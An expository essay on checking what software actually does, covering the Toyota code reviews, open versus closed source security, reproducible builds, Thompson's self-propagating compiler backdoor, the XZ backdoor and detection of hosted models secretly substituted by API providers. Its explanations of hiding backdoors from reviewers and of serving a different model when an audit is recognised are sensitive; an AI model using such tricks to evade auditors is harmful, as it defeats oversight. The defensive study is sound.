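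The two reviews differed on several points of fact:

| | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the code | About 4 months | About 18 months |
| Source code of the monitor chip, which supervises the main processor | Did not receive it | Reviewed it |
| Error correction in the main processor's memory | Counted it as a safeguard | Reported that there was none |
| Throttle command | Described throttle variables as protected by multiple copies | Found no second copy of the target throttle angle |
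| Largest use of the stack, the memory for temporary data | 41%, calculated by Toyota | 94%, before allowing for functions that call themselves |

Reading the code more carefully would not have resolved all of these. Some memory chips correct flipped bits in hardware, and the program can look the same whether or not the chip does this. Barr's slides state that NASA was told the chip had this protection. An assessor can, however, work out the stack figure from the code. Barr found that Toyota's calculation had left out about 350 functions and the operating system's use of the stack. An overflowing stack can damage other data in memory, including the record of active tasks.

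The experts were also answering different questions. NASA looked for proof that the electronics had caused the reported accelerations. In a civil trial, Barr needed to show only that the software was a more likely cause than anything else. He admits in his slides that he could not identify the specific defects with complete certainty, because restarting the car erases the evidence. But in a blog post reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he wrote that his team had found the specific defects that NASA had been unable to find.

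The weakest part of Barr's explanation is that it requires a coincidence. If the driver presses or releases the brake after Task X has died, the monitor chip detects the discrepancy and cuts the engine's power. The acceleration therefore continues only if the driver was already pressing the brake, at least lightly, when the task died and never fully released it. Barr argued that many drivers who pump the brake do not release it fully. That is plausible, but nobody could check whether it had happened in Bookout's car.

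According to Insurance Journal's *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3 Million Verdict* (2013), the jury sided with the plaintiffs and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before it could decide on punitive damages. IEEE Spectrum's *Toyota enters into settlement talks over sudden unintended acceleration* reports that the jury also found "reckless disregard", and that Toyota continued to deny publicly that electronics were to blame.

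Source access settled some questions about what the software could do, such as whether the throttle command had a second copy, but not what the software had done in one car in 2007. Answering that would have required a record kept by the car, and NASA had already noted that the car had no means of capturing its software's state before such an event.

### Code that an outsider can check

NASA's difficulties show that an assessor needs more than the source code, including a specification. The engineers wanted to know whether each task always finished in time, but the code contained no stated deadlines, so they inferred them from how often each task ran. Without help, their tool could not analyse any of the functions they had selected. It also had to use the model of a similar processor, because Toyota treated the details of its own processor as a trade secret. Every function the tool managed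 to analyse used less than 10% of the time available. This was reassuring, but the tool considered one task at a time and could not show what happened when many ran together.

The team was also short of time. Toyota had assured the team that no function in its software could call itself, directly or through others, more than once along any path. NASA traced one such function and found that it called itself twice, which Toyota's engineers confirmed. The team did not analyse other functions of this kind. It also built a version of the main processor's software that could run outside the car, so that it could be put through huge numbers of automatically generated tests, but began this work only in mid-July, a month before the study ended.

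The way Toyota's programmers had written the code made it slower to assess. Space engineers commonly limit functions to 60 or 75 lines so that a reviewer can follow them, and Toyota's software had 200 longer ones. It also had more than 11,000 global variables, which many parts of a program can change. seL4's designers, by contrast, wrote their kernel to be easier to prove correct. If the effort of a proof grew in proportion to the program's length, 280,000 lines would take over 600 person-years at seL4's rate, and code that wasn't written to be proved correct would probably take longer.

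A manufacturer can avoid most of this work by making safety depend on a small part of the system. Barr proposed a single rule for Toyota's monitor chip, which would restart the main processor if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The chip already had the inputs and spare memory it needed. The rule would protect the driver whether a bug or a flipped bit had stopped the task, and an assessor could realistically prove that it works. The proof would require the monitor chip's source code, which a Toyota witness testified the company did not receive from the supplier.

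## Whether published source code makes software safer

Toyota let a few chosen experts read its code for a limited time, whereas anyone can read the code of open-source software. Many programmers believe this makes open-source software safer. Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open source, summed up the belief in the slogan "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, quotes it alongside a retort by Elias Levy, who moderated the security mailing list Bugtraq: "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?"

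### The many-eyes argument

The slogan condenses an argument with four premises:

1. People can read the code.
2. People with the right skills do read it.
3. They report the flaws they find.
4. The fixes reach users.

If any one of these is false, flaws remain in the software people use. Publishing the code guarantees only that people have access to it, and some code is hard to read. Toyota's code, for example, would have deterred most volunteers even if it had been published.

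Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source library OpenSSL, is the best-known evidence that skilled people may not be reading published code. A large share of the world's web servers use OpenSSL to encrypt their traffic. One of its features lets a computer check that a connection still works by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request includes the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check that the length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and get back about 64 kilobytes of adjacent server memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key.

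An outside contributor wrote the feature, one of OpenSSL's main developers reviewed it, and it was released in March 2012. Nobody reported the missing check until April 2014, when two groups found it independently. Neel Mehta of Google found it by reading the source code. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company, found it while working on a tool that tests programs from the outside and would have worked on a closed-source library too. Experienced C programmers look for this kind of mistake, so probably very few had read that code closely. Only one person was working full-time on OpenSSL, and donations came to about $2,000 a year.

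Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* examines 140 vulnerabilities reported between 1998 and 2005 in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers have long put security first. Of these, 87 were already in the version the study started from, and their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years after that version's release. The true median is higher if some of the original vulnerabilities were still undiscovered in 2005. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, as Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* recounts.

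Schryen writes that the 2.6-year figure seems to refute Raymond. It does show that reviewers were slow to find flaws, but nobody has a matching figure for a comparable closed system, where flaws might last longer. Reviewing the code also helped, since Ozment and Schechter found that reports of original vulnerabilities were becoming less frequent. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and reached the same conclusion for both OpenBSD and the Firefox browser. However, Firefox had almost ten times as many known vulnerabilities per line of code as OpenBSD. Both are open source, so something else must account for that difference.

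Not everyone who finds a flaw reports it. Criminals can use or sell it. Ross Anderson writes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that the US government prefers to hear about some vulnerabilities first, so that its agencies can exploit them for a while. Exploiting Heartbleed left no trace in ordinary server logs, so attackers may have known about it before it was disclosed in April 2014.

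Fixes protect only the users who install them, and they show attackers where the flaw was. Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, wrote in 2005 that most attacks over networks used vulnerabilities for which a patch already existed. He also describes Eric Rescorla's argument that if a program has a great many unrelated vulnerabilities, removing one hardly makes it safer, while announcing the fix makes unpatched copies easy to attack. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a program at a constant rate for years. But the argument is weaker if attackers would soon have found the same flaw themselves, and two groups did find Heartbleed at about the same time.

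### Secrecy and Anderson's model

Opponents of publication point out that attackers can read the code too, and that secrecy slows them down. Cryptographers have resisted this reasoning since the nineteenth century. They assume that the enemy knows how a system works and rely only on a secret key, which, unlike the design of a large program, is easy to replace if it leaks.

Secrecy can nevertheless work for a long time. For years, hardly anyone outside the payment industry examined the special processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000 and soon found many more. Anderson, one of the researchers, judged the technology largely ineffective. Secrecy had delayed the attacks, but it had also kept away people who might have found the flaws early enough to fix them.

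Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, gave this trade-off a mathematical form in 2002. Suppose a program has many bugs, and a random test triggers bug *i* with a small probability *E*ᵢ. The bug then has a probability of about e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*) of surviving *t* tests. Adding up all the bugs gives the probability *E* that the next test will fail:

*E* = Σ *E*ᵢ · e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*) ≈ *K*/*t*

After *t* tests, the testers have removed most bugs that occur more often than once in *t* tests, and much rarer bugs add little to the failure rate. In a large program whose bugs vary widely in frequency, the failure rate is therefore roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with.

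Now suppose that bugs are *λ* times harder to find without the source code. Anderson cites an estimate that *λ* is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. If testers have the source and attackers do not, attackers find flaws at a rate of only *K*/(*λt*). But if the testers don't have it either, their *t* tests are worth only *t*/*λ*, and the attackers' rate is

(1/*λ*) · *K*/(*t*/*λ*) = *K*/*t*

When neither testers nor attackers have the source, an attacker needs as long to find a flaw as if everyone had it. For example, take *K* = 1, *λ* = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing. With open source, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. With closed source, the testing is equivalent to only 2,000 hours with the source. An attacker with the source would therefore need 2,000 hours, but one without it needs five times as long, or 10,000 hours again.

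A closed-source company's own staff do have the source, of course. Anderson replies that a large commercial product may have dozens of paid testers but tens of thousands of outside ones, whose combined effort soon outweighs that of the staff. His model also shows what happens when it does not. If the staff test for *a* hours and outsiders for *b* hours, attackers find flaws at these rates:

open: *K*/(*a* + *b*)

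closed: *K*/(*λa* + *b*)

For the same amount of testing, the closed program is therefore safer, and noticeably safer if the staff do most of the testing. Publishing the source improves safety only if it attracts more than (*λ* − 1)*a* extra hours of testing from outsiders who report what they find. With *λ* = 5 and *a* = 10,000 hours of staff testing, that is 40,000 hours. A popular project may attract that much, but an obscure one almost certainly won't.

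### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson's result assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them immediately. He did not think real systems met these conditions, and he used the model to identify which departures from them matter.

Some differences favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully when they know that strangers will read their code, which lowers *K*. Users of open-source programs may also be more likely to send useful reports of problems instead of just restarting the computer after a crash. When Anderson wrote, Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If *K* and the quality of testing had been equal, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Anderson inferred that better code or better testing made up for Linux's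 smaller number of users.

Vendors' incentives also matter. Anderson's team often met companies that kept quiet about bugs and shipped a patch only under pressure, for example after television coverage. One vendor spent the whole grace period before publication arguing internally about which department was to blame. A vendor can't stop outsiders from seeing an unfixed flaw if the source code is published.

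Other differences favour attackers. When somebody publishes a new kind of attack, attackers may be able to search Linux's source quickly for places where it works, while tests for Windows take longer to construct. Linux is then more exposed until its developers catch up. Attackers can also see from source code which parts are new and therefore most likely to have bugs. Volunteers mostly fix problems that annoy them, and Anderson doubted that they would give Linux's smartcard drivers as much attention as an enemy government might.

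Attackers have a further advantage whether or not the code is open, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to find them all. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which occurs once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that these include the attacker's is only 0.1%.

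The model does not describe planted backdoors well. The person who put the overdose into the dose calculator already knows the device number, so publishing the source doesn't help that attacker, but it lets the hospital find the bad line. With insider sabotage, openness helps defenders more than attackers, provided that the sabotage is in the published text and someone reads it. Whoever planted the XZ backdoor, discovered in 2024, deliberately kept part of it out of the public repository.

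### Schryen's comparison of 17 packages

Anderson called for data. Schryen compared eight open and nine closed packages, including browsers, email programs, web servers, office software, operating systems and databases. He took the vulnerabilities from a US government database as it stood in January 2009 and searched for the patches by hand. For four kinds of program, he had exactly one closed and one open package:

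| Package | Average days between disclosures | Highly severe | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 7 (closed) | 13 | 46% | 66% |
| Firefox 2 (open) | 5 | 37% | 20% |
| Outlook Express 6 (closed) | 121 | 39% | 65% |
| Thunderbird 1 (open) | 14 | 47% | 5% |
| IIS 5 web server (closed) | 41 | 36% | 48% |
| Apache 2 web server (open) | 41 | 19% | 26% |
| Microsoft Office 2003 (closed) | 19 | 68% | 4% |
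| OpenOffice 2 (open) | 63 | 63% | 21% |

The intervals between vulnerability disclosures show no consistent pattern. Schryen's *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (2009) reported shorter intervals for open source in half the cases and no difference in the rest. But in the 2011 figures, OpenOffice went more than three times as long between disclosures as Microsoft Office. For 12 of the 17 packages, vulnerabilities appeared at a roughly steady rate, as Rescorla had suspected.

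In the median open-source package, 30% of vulnerabilities were highly severe, compared with 46% in the median closed-source one. Schryen calculated a 6% probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance. This is just above the conventional limit of 5%, so he counted the difference as not significant. With eight packages against nine, only a very large difference could have been significant, so the result is compatible with either no difference or a substantial one.

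The median share of flaws left unpatched was 17.6% for open-source packages and 30.4% for closed-source ones. The share varied far more among closed-source vendors. Microsoft left two-thirds of the flaws in Internet Explorer and Outlook Express unpatched but only 4% of those in Office, and it concentrated on patching severe flaws. Schryen concluded that patching depends more on a vendor's policy than on whether development is open or closed, although he thought that open development seems to prevent extremely bad patching.

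### Why counts of vulnerabilities mislead

None of these figures shows how many vulnerabilities a program has. The number that people publish is a product of three quantities:

published = existing × share found × share of those published

Suppose one program has 1,000 vulnerabilities and another has 100. If people have found and published 3% of the first program's vulnerabilities and 60% of the second's, the public record lists 30 for the first and 60 for the second. The second program looks twice as bad, although it has a tenth as many flaws. The gap between Thunderbird's 110 published vulnerabilities and Outlook Express's 23 could reflect differences in the code, in the number of people searching, or in what the vendors disclosed.

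The share of vulnerabilities that people find depends on how hard they search, and Ozment and Schechter note that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, how long they spent or how skilled they were. Vendors' habits also affect how much gets published. In an audit before the study began, even OpenBSD's developers repaired numerous vulnerabilities without reporting them. Oracle's database had no published vulnerabilities for its first 202 days, and then ten appeared on one day. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006), an analysis of a widely used public list of vulnerabilities, warns that its data come from an "uncontrolled population" of reports.

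Security experts disagree about whether a product's past vulnerabilities are evidence of poor security. Christey (2006) argued in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* that a long history of bugs does not show that a product is now less secure than others. He preferred to ask how extensively people had audited the product, who they were, and how complex the remaining flaws were. Crispin Cowan (2006) replied that past performance is often one of the best predictors available, because security changes only gradually unless, for example, a new maintainer takes over. Cowan is probably right about a single product with stable developers and steady scrutiny. Comparing an open program with a closed one is harder, since they may have received completely different scrutiny.

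### Cal.com and Discourse

The dispute over secrecy revived in April 2026, after AI models had become good at finding vulnerabilities in source code. On 14 April, the scheduling company Cal.com announced it was closing its code after five years as open source. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet compared open source to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He argued that exploiting an application used to take a skilled person a long time, but now anyone can have an AI model scan the published code. The company still publishes a version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, but says it has rewritten core parts of its production system, including authentication.

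Cal.com offered little evidence. Pumfleet's main example is the 27-year-old BSD bug, which was found and publicised by Anthropic, not by a criminal. The company's press release, *Open source is collapsing under AI-powered threats* (2026), quotes the head of a security firm, who says open-source applications are 5 to 10 times easier to exploit, but it gives no source for the figure. Even if the figure is right, it only describes *λ*, and in Anderson's model a high *λ* helps defenders as much as attackers unless something breaks the symmetry.

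Discourse (2026), whose open-source forum software runs more than 22,000 communities, publicly refused to follow Cal.com in closing its code. It argued that closing the code mainly reduces the number of defenders who can see the whole system. Attackers can still study the parts of a web application that run in the user's browser and probe the server from outside. Discourse also suspected that Cal.com's real reasons were commercial, such as preventing competitors from copying its code, but gave no evidence.

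Discourse says it uses an AI model to check hundreds of components of its software for security flaws, one at a time. For each suspected flaw, an AI agent must write a test that demonstrates it on a working copy of the software, and only demonstrated flaws go to a person. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues that these scans had found. Discourse estimates the retail price of a full scan at $2,000, though it pays about $50 through a subsidised subscription. The year before, it spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security scans that it considers worse.

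These figures support Discourse's case less than it suggests. The company's own scans found the 50 flaws in its public code, and a closed-source company can run the same scans. Cheap scanning by staff increases *a* in Anderson's model, which favours the closed program. Discourse has two better arguments. Hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches, which a closed product would not have received. And a company that knows attackers can read its code has a strong reason to scan it before they do, while one that feels protected by secrecy may put this off.

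Other critics replied that AI can read executables too. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* called the decision "security through obscurity" and cited a frontier model that reconstructed a 1986 Apple II program, tiny by modern standards, from its machine code and found a bug. AI models can also analyse much larger executables, so *λ* is falling for software that customers install. But customers of a remote service have no executable to analyse, so Cal.com's secrecy protects more than FOSS Force suggests, except where the production system still shares code with Cal.diy.

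In 2005, Anderson suggested studying programs that had split into an open and a closed version. Cal.com and Cal.diy are such a pair and may eventually provide data for such a study, but comparing them will be difficult because hobbyists' installations and a company's customer database attract different attackers.

### Open to inspection and inspected

AI models could make the many-eyes argument more realistic, because they can review code that people find tedious, such as smartcard drivers. But a scan by one model finds only some of the flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same code from three widely used open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates, false alarms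 and issues that could not arise in practice. Of these 121 issues, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by only one.

Such a small overlap suggests that many issues remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same method gives a rough estimate here. On average, each model found about 48 issues and shared about 8 with each of the others, so it found about 16% of what another model had found. If it also found 16% of all the issues, there were about 300 in total, and the three models together missed more than half. This estimate would be too high if the models specialise in different kinds of flaw, and too low if they all tend to find the easy ones.

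Echo sells security, and the result suits its business because it implies that customers need more than one model and help fixing what the models find. Echo has not named the projects because their maintainers are still dealing with the flaws, so nobody else can repeat the test yet. Many of the issues were also minor. The models rated 45% of their findings as high or critical, but only 26% kept that rating after validation.

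Publishing source code therefore lets people inspect it but does not show that anyone has. Evidence of inspection would be a record of who examined which parts of which version, what methods they used, and what they found and fixed. Two teams spent months examining Toyota's closed code, while OpenSSL's public code contained Heartbleed for two years. A hospital choosing between two dose calculators could reasonably prefer a closed one with a thorough independent audit to an open one that nobody has examined. With the open one, though, the hospital could commission its own audit, or have a second team check the first team's work, without the maker's permission.

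## Whether the running system is the one that was examined

An assessor's findings about source code apply to an executable only if it was built from that code. Suppose the dose calculator's manufacturer publishes source code without the extra branch, but ships devices whose executable still contains the comparison with 3141592653. Reviewers could read every published line and correctly prove that the code always gives a dose of 2 mg per kilogram, but the patient on the bad device would still get ten times the right dose.

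An executable may differ from its declared source even if the manufacturer is honest. An engineer may have built it from an old copy of the source, or an intruder may have tampered with the computer that built it. *Lila* (2026), a paper on monitoring builds, calls the match between published executables and their declared source a fundamental trust assumption of software distribution.

### Rebuilding the executable

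An assessor can compile the source again and compare the result with the shipped file. For the dose calculator, the clean function would take up 4 bytes and the shipped one 16. But two builds of a large program often differ even when nobody has tampered with either. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, attributes this mainly to timestamps, then to the names of the build folders, both of which build tools write into the finished files. An assessor who finds thousands of differing bytes can't easily tell whether a few of them belong to a backdoor.

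A reproducible build removes the harmless differences, so that any remaining one needs an explanation. Under the definition in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, the check works like this:

1. The maker publishes the source code, the build instructions and the relevant details of the build environment, such as compiler versions and settings.
2. Anyone who wants to check the executable recreates that environment and builds the program.
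3. They calculate a cryptographic hash of their own file and of the distributed one. A hash is a short number calculated from a whole file, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same one. If the hashes match, the files are identical.

Debian is a free operating system assembled from tens of thousands of packages. In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs in its next release could be rebuilt bit for bit, with 512 source packages still failing. For security updates to the current release, the figure was 82.7%, but only 15 source packages failed. That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages must be reproducible to enter the next release, and that existing ones must not get worse. Older failures can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions.

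*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that users gain nothing from reproducible builds until independent verifiers rebuild the software and compare the files, and installation tools act on the results. It adds that very few such verifiers exist. Levsen counted five or six for Debian, including one he ran himself, and asked his audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in him. He also stressed that building insecure software reproducibly does not make it secure.

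### Thompson's compiler

A rebuild depends on the compiler, which is itself an executable that somebody compiled. Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed what can follow from this. Thompson was one of the creators of the Unix operating system, and his argument starts with something harmless. C programmers write `\v` for a character called the vertical tab, which has the code number 11. The C compiler is written in C, so its own source can contain this line:

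```c
if (c == 'v') return '\v';
```

The number 11 does not appear in the current source. An older version had `return 11;` instead, and compiling it produced an executable that could translate `\v`. The programmers could then replace the number in the source with the symbol. Each new compiler now gets the number from the executable that compiled it.

Malicious behaviour can persist in the same way. A compiler could have two hidden rules. When it compiles a dose calculator, it inserts the overdose. When it compiles its own source code, it inserts both rules into the new compiler. Whoever planted the rules had to write them in source code once, but could delete them after compiling it. From then on, the source code of both the calculator and the compiler is clean, but every calculator compiled in the normal way still contains the overdose. A reproducible build doesn't help, because everybody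 who uses this compiler gets the same bad executable.

Thompson's target was the Unix program that checks passwords. Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson actually subverted another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and that the group never detected it. Two Air Force evaluators, Karger and Schell, had described the possibility a decade earlier. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this rules out nearly all computer use, since he extended the warning to processor microcode.

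### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's method, which develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998, detects such a compiler with the help of an unrelated one. Call the suspect compiler's executable *A*, its published source *S*, and the unrelated compiler *T*. Write *c*(*S*, *X*) for the executable that compiler *X* produces from *S*. In the simplest case, where the makers used *A*'s own source to produce the compiler that built it, the assessor proceeds as follows:

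1. Compile *S* with *A* and check that *c*(*S*, *A*) = *A*. If this fails, the assessor has not reproduced the original build conditions. A malicious compiler passes this check.
2. Compile *S* with *T*, which gives a new compiler *B* = *c*(*S*, *T*).
3. Compile *S* again, this time with *B*, and compare *c*(*S*, *B*) with *A*.

*A* and *B* contain different instructions because different compilers translated them. But if *A* corresponds to *S*, then *A* and *B* carry out the same program and must give the same output for the same input. *A* produces a copy of itself when it compiles *S*, so *B* must also produce *A*, bit for bit, when it compiles *S* in step 3. If *A* contains hidden rules, *B* does not have them, because *A* played no part in making *B*. The file from step 3 then lacks the rules, and the comparison fails.

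*T* doesn't have to be a good compiler. It can be slow and even contain backdoors, provided none of them affects the compilation of *S* in the same way as those in *A*. An attacker would therefore have to subvert both compilers, and an assessor can repeat the check with more compilers.

Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs made the same mistakes, and diverse double-compiling may seem to rely on the independence those programs lacked. In his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), Wheeler replies that their programs had to agree on a million inputs, while his compilers have to agree on only one. Two compilers are also very unlikely to acquire the same self-copying backdoor by accident. His reply is sound for sabotage, but both compilers could still share an ordinary bug, which the method would miss.

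Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and applied it to four compilers, including GCC, which is widely used in industry, and a small one with a deliberate backdoor. The practical difficulties came mostly from incomplete records. He found it hard to recreate the GCC executable in Fedora, a Linux distribution, even with help from its makers, because distributors don't always write down exactly how they built a file.

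A match shows only that *A* contains nothing that is missing from *S*. Somebody still has to read *S* and repeat the check for each release, since an attacker could put the hidden rules into one version's source and delete them from the next. The assessor also has to trust the computer that runs the check and the program that compares the files. Wheeler suggests including the operating system in *A* so that the check covers it, but the assessor would still have to trust the hardware. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) recommends a different defence, bootstrappable builds, in which engineers start from a very small program and build everything else from source in stages. It adds that the verifiers' own software is not yet fully reproducible.

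### The XZ backdoor

The XZ attack of 2024 put a backdoor in XZ, an open-source compression library that many Linux systems include, without using a corrupt compiler. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for more than two years and became a maintainer. The project kept its source code in a public repository, but it also published each release as an archive file, and Linux distributions built their packages from the archives. The backdoor was in two releases, from late February and 9 March, and could let an attacker into computers through SSH, the standard program for remote logins.

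Most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as compressed test data, but the instructions that activated it during a build were only in the archives. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), looking at the repository revealed nothing amiss.

Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that SSH logins on his test systems had become slow. His measurements in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) show a failed login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He at first suspected a problem with Debian's package alone, but then traced the delay into the library and compared the archive with the repository. In his report of 29 March, he could therefore identify the exact line that was in the archive but missing from the public source, and link to each change that had added malicious files. If the library had been closed-source, Freund could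 still have found suspicious instructions in the executable, but he would have had no public history to compare them with.

He caught the backdoor before most distributions had adopted the new releases. This was partly luck, because the delay came from one slow step in the hidden code, and a more efficient version might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The backdoor also stayed inactive under some of the tools an investigator would use.

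Rebuilding the package from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, argues that reproducible builds could still have exposed it. Distributors could have built the library from both the archive and the repository and compared the two executables. The malicious instructions took effect only in certain kinds of build, so the test would have had to use one of those. Distributors also have to decide which text counts as the source, since reviewers who read the repository had not examined the text that the distributions compiled.

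### Huawei's evaluation centre

British experts had the same problem with closed software that they were allowed to read. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, gave source code to an evaluation centre in Banbury so that specialists could look for risks to British networks. Huawei indirectly owned the centre, and an Oversight Board reported on its work.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018) gave "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. According to Commsrisk, one of the main reasons was that the software in the networks might differ from the software the centre had examined. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted every Huawei product in the country to have repeatable builds, so that the evaluators could compile the source they held and routinely show that the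 result was equivalent to the executable in the network. Until they could do this, even a careful review of the source gave them little evidence about the equipment in use.

Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reports that Huawei also had insufficient control over security-critical software components from other companies, including some that would lose long-term support in 2020.

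The next year's report found further significant technical problems and repeated the "limited assurance" verdict. But Li and Soo report in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state* that it ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause of the defects. The failure to match source with executables was thus not evidence of sabotage, though it prevented the evaluators from excluding sabotage by reading the source.

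Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* describes a later report in which the board credited Huawei with "considerable progress" in some areas but saw no overall improvement in the quality of its software engineering and security over three years.

### Proving what runs on a server

Britain's evaluators could at least obtain the equipment. Users of a remote service cannot, and even if the operator publishes an executable, they cannot see whether the server runs it. Remote attestation addresses this with a chip in the server that holds a secret key which the operator is not supposed to be able to extract. In outline:

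1. When the server starts, the chip records a hash of the software that it loads.
2. A user's device sends a random number, so that the server can't replay an old answer.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with its secret key.
4. The device checks the signature and looks for the hash on a list of approved software. It sends data only if both are in order, encrypted so that only that server can read it.

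The list has to be public, or the operator could approve a special version for a single victim. It also has to be hard to alter afterwards. In a simple design, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so anyone who kept the latest hash would notice if the operator removed or changed an earlier entry.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers handle some AI requests from its devices. Willison (2024) quotes the company's promise to publish the software image of every production build and record the releases in an append-only log. Apple's devices are to send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires that staff have no way to bypass the privacy protections, such as by loading extra software, even during a serious outage, and that attackers be unable to single out a particular user's data.

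Techstrong IT reports that researchers can download the releases, run them on a virtual machine and debug them, though with demonstration models. Apple has published source code for only some of the components. Assessors have the rest as executables, as they would with any closed-source program they had installed, which is much better than having only the answers that a server sends back. They can reverse-engineer the executables, and attestation then links their findings to the machines that handle users' data.

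Attestation still depends on Apple for the chips and for the list of genuine keys. A company that could sign false hashes could run any software without attestation revealing it. Attestation also identifies the software but does not show whether it is safe. A server can correctly report the hash of a program that contains a serious flaw, and an attacker may exploit that flaw after the chip has recorded the hash.

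### Which model answers

A file of weights can be hashed like any other file. If a developer publishes the hash of an open-weight model, a hospital that runs the model on its own computers can confirm that it has the same weights the auditors examined. Most users instead send requests to a provider through an API, an interface for other programs, and get back only text, so they cannot hash the weights themselves.

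A provider may secretly answer with a different model from the one it advertises, usually to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this "model substitution". The replacement could be a smaller model, or the same one with its weights rounded to fewer digits. A provider could also mix real and substituted answers, or use the advertised model whenever it recognises a benchmark question. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in a similar way, with software that detected when a car was being tested. This method defeats any auditor whose requests look different from those of ordinary customers.

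Comparing a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy is difficult because language models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, and honest providers use different settings and hardware. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for this. The test uses the probability of each response under the advertised model. It can adjust for the effect of temperature on these probabilities, but a different model produces some responses that remain unusual at any temperature. The auditor therefore has to calculate the probabilities, which is straightforward only if the advertised model's weights are available.

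The study collected 143,955 responses from providers serving two open-weight models and from six substitutes. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a provider substituted 10% of the responses, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. These are good results for so small a share, since an auditor who sends 200 requests would get only about 20 substituted answers, all unmarked.

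A positive result is not enough to accuse a provider of cheating. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 providers cheat in this way. With the figures above, the test would catch about 35 of them but could also flag up to 66 honest ones, so as few as about a third of the flagged providers would be cheating. Repeating the test helps if the false alarm was due to chance, but not if it was caused by an unusual, legitimate configuration.

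Ordinary customers can check less than auditors can, because they may have only the responses they have already received. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a check for them based on the reasoning summaries that some services display. It warns that methods relying only on a model's answers or style have limited robustness against realistic substitution. Attestation would give stronger evidence if the server's signed report included hashes of both the weights and the software. The customer would still need to trust the chip, but would not have to infer the model's identity from its writing.

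### Why retraining gives different weights

A hash can show that two people have the same weights, but not where the weights came from. A reproducible build lets people check where an executable came from. The equivalent for a neural network would be to publish the training data and code, let somebody else repeat the training, and compare the results. This seldom works, even for people who can afford to repeat the training.

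Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. A developer can easily remove this source of variation by publishing the number the computer used to generate both. The remaining variation comes from rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each addition gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result.

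The graphics processors (GPUs) that train neural networks split long sums into thousands of parts and may combine them in a different order each time, which can slightly change the result. Training then amplifies these differences, because each correction starts from the weights that the previous one produced. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports an experiment in which training the same small network 1,000 times produced 1,000 different sets of weights. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the initial weights can lead to a very different final model.

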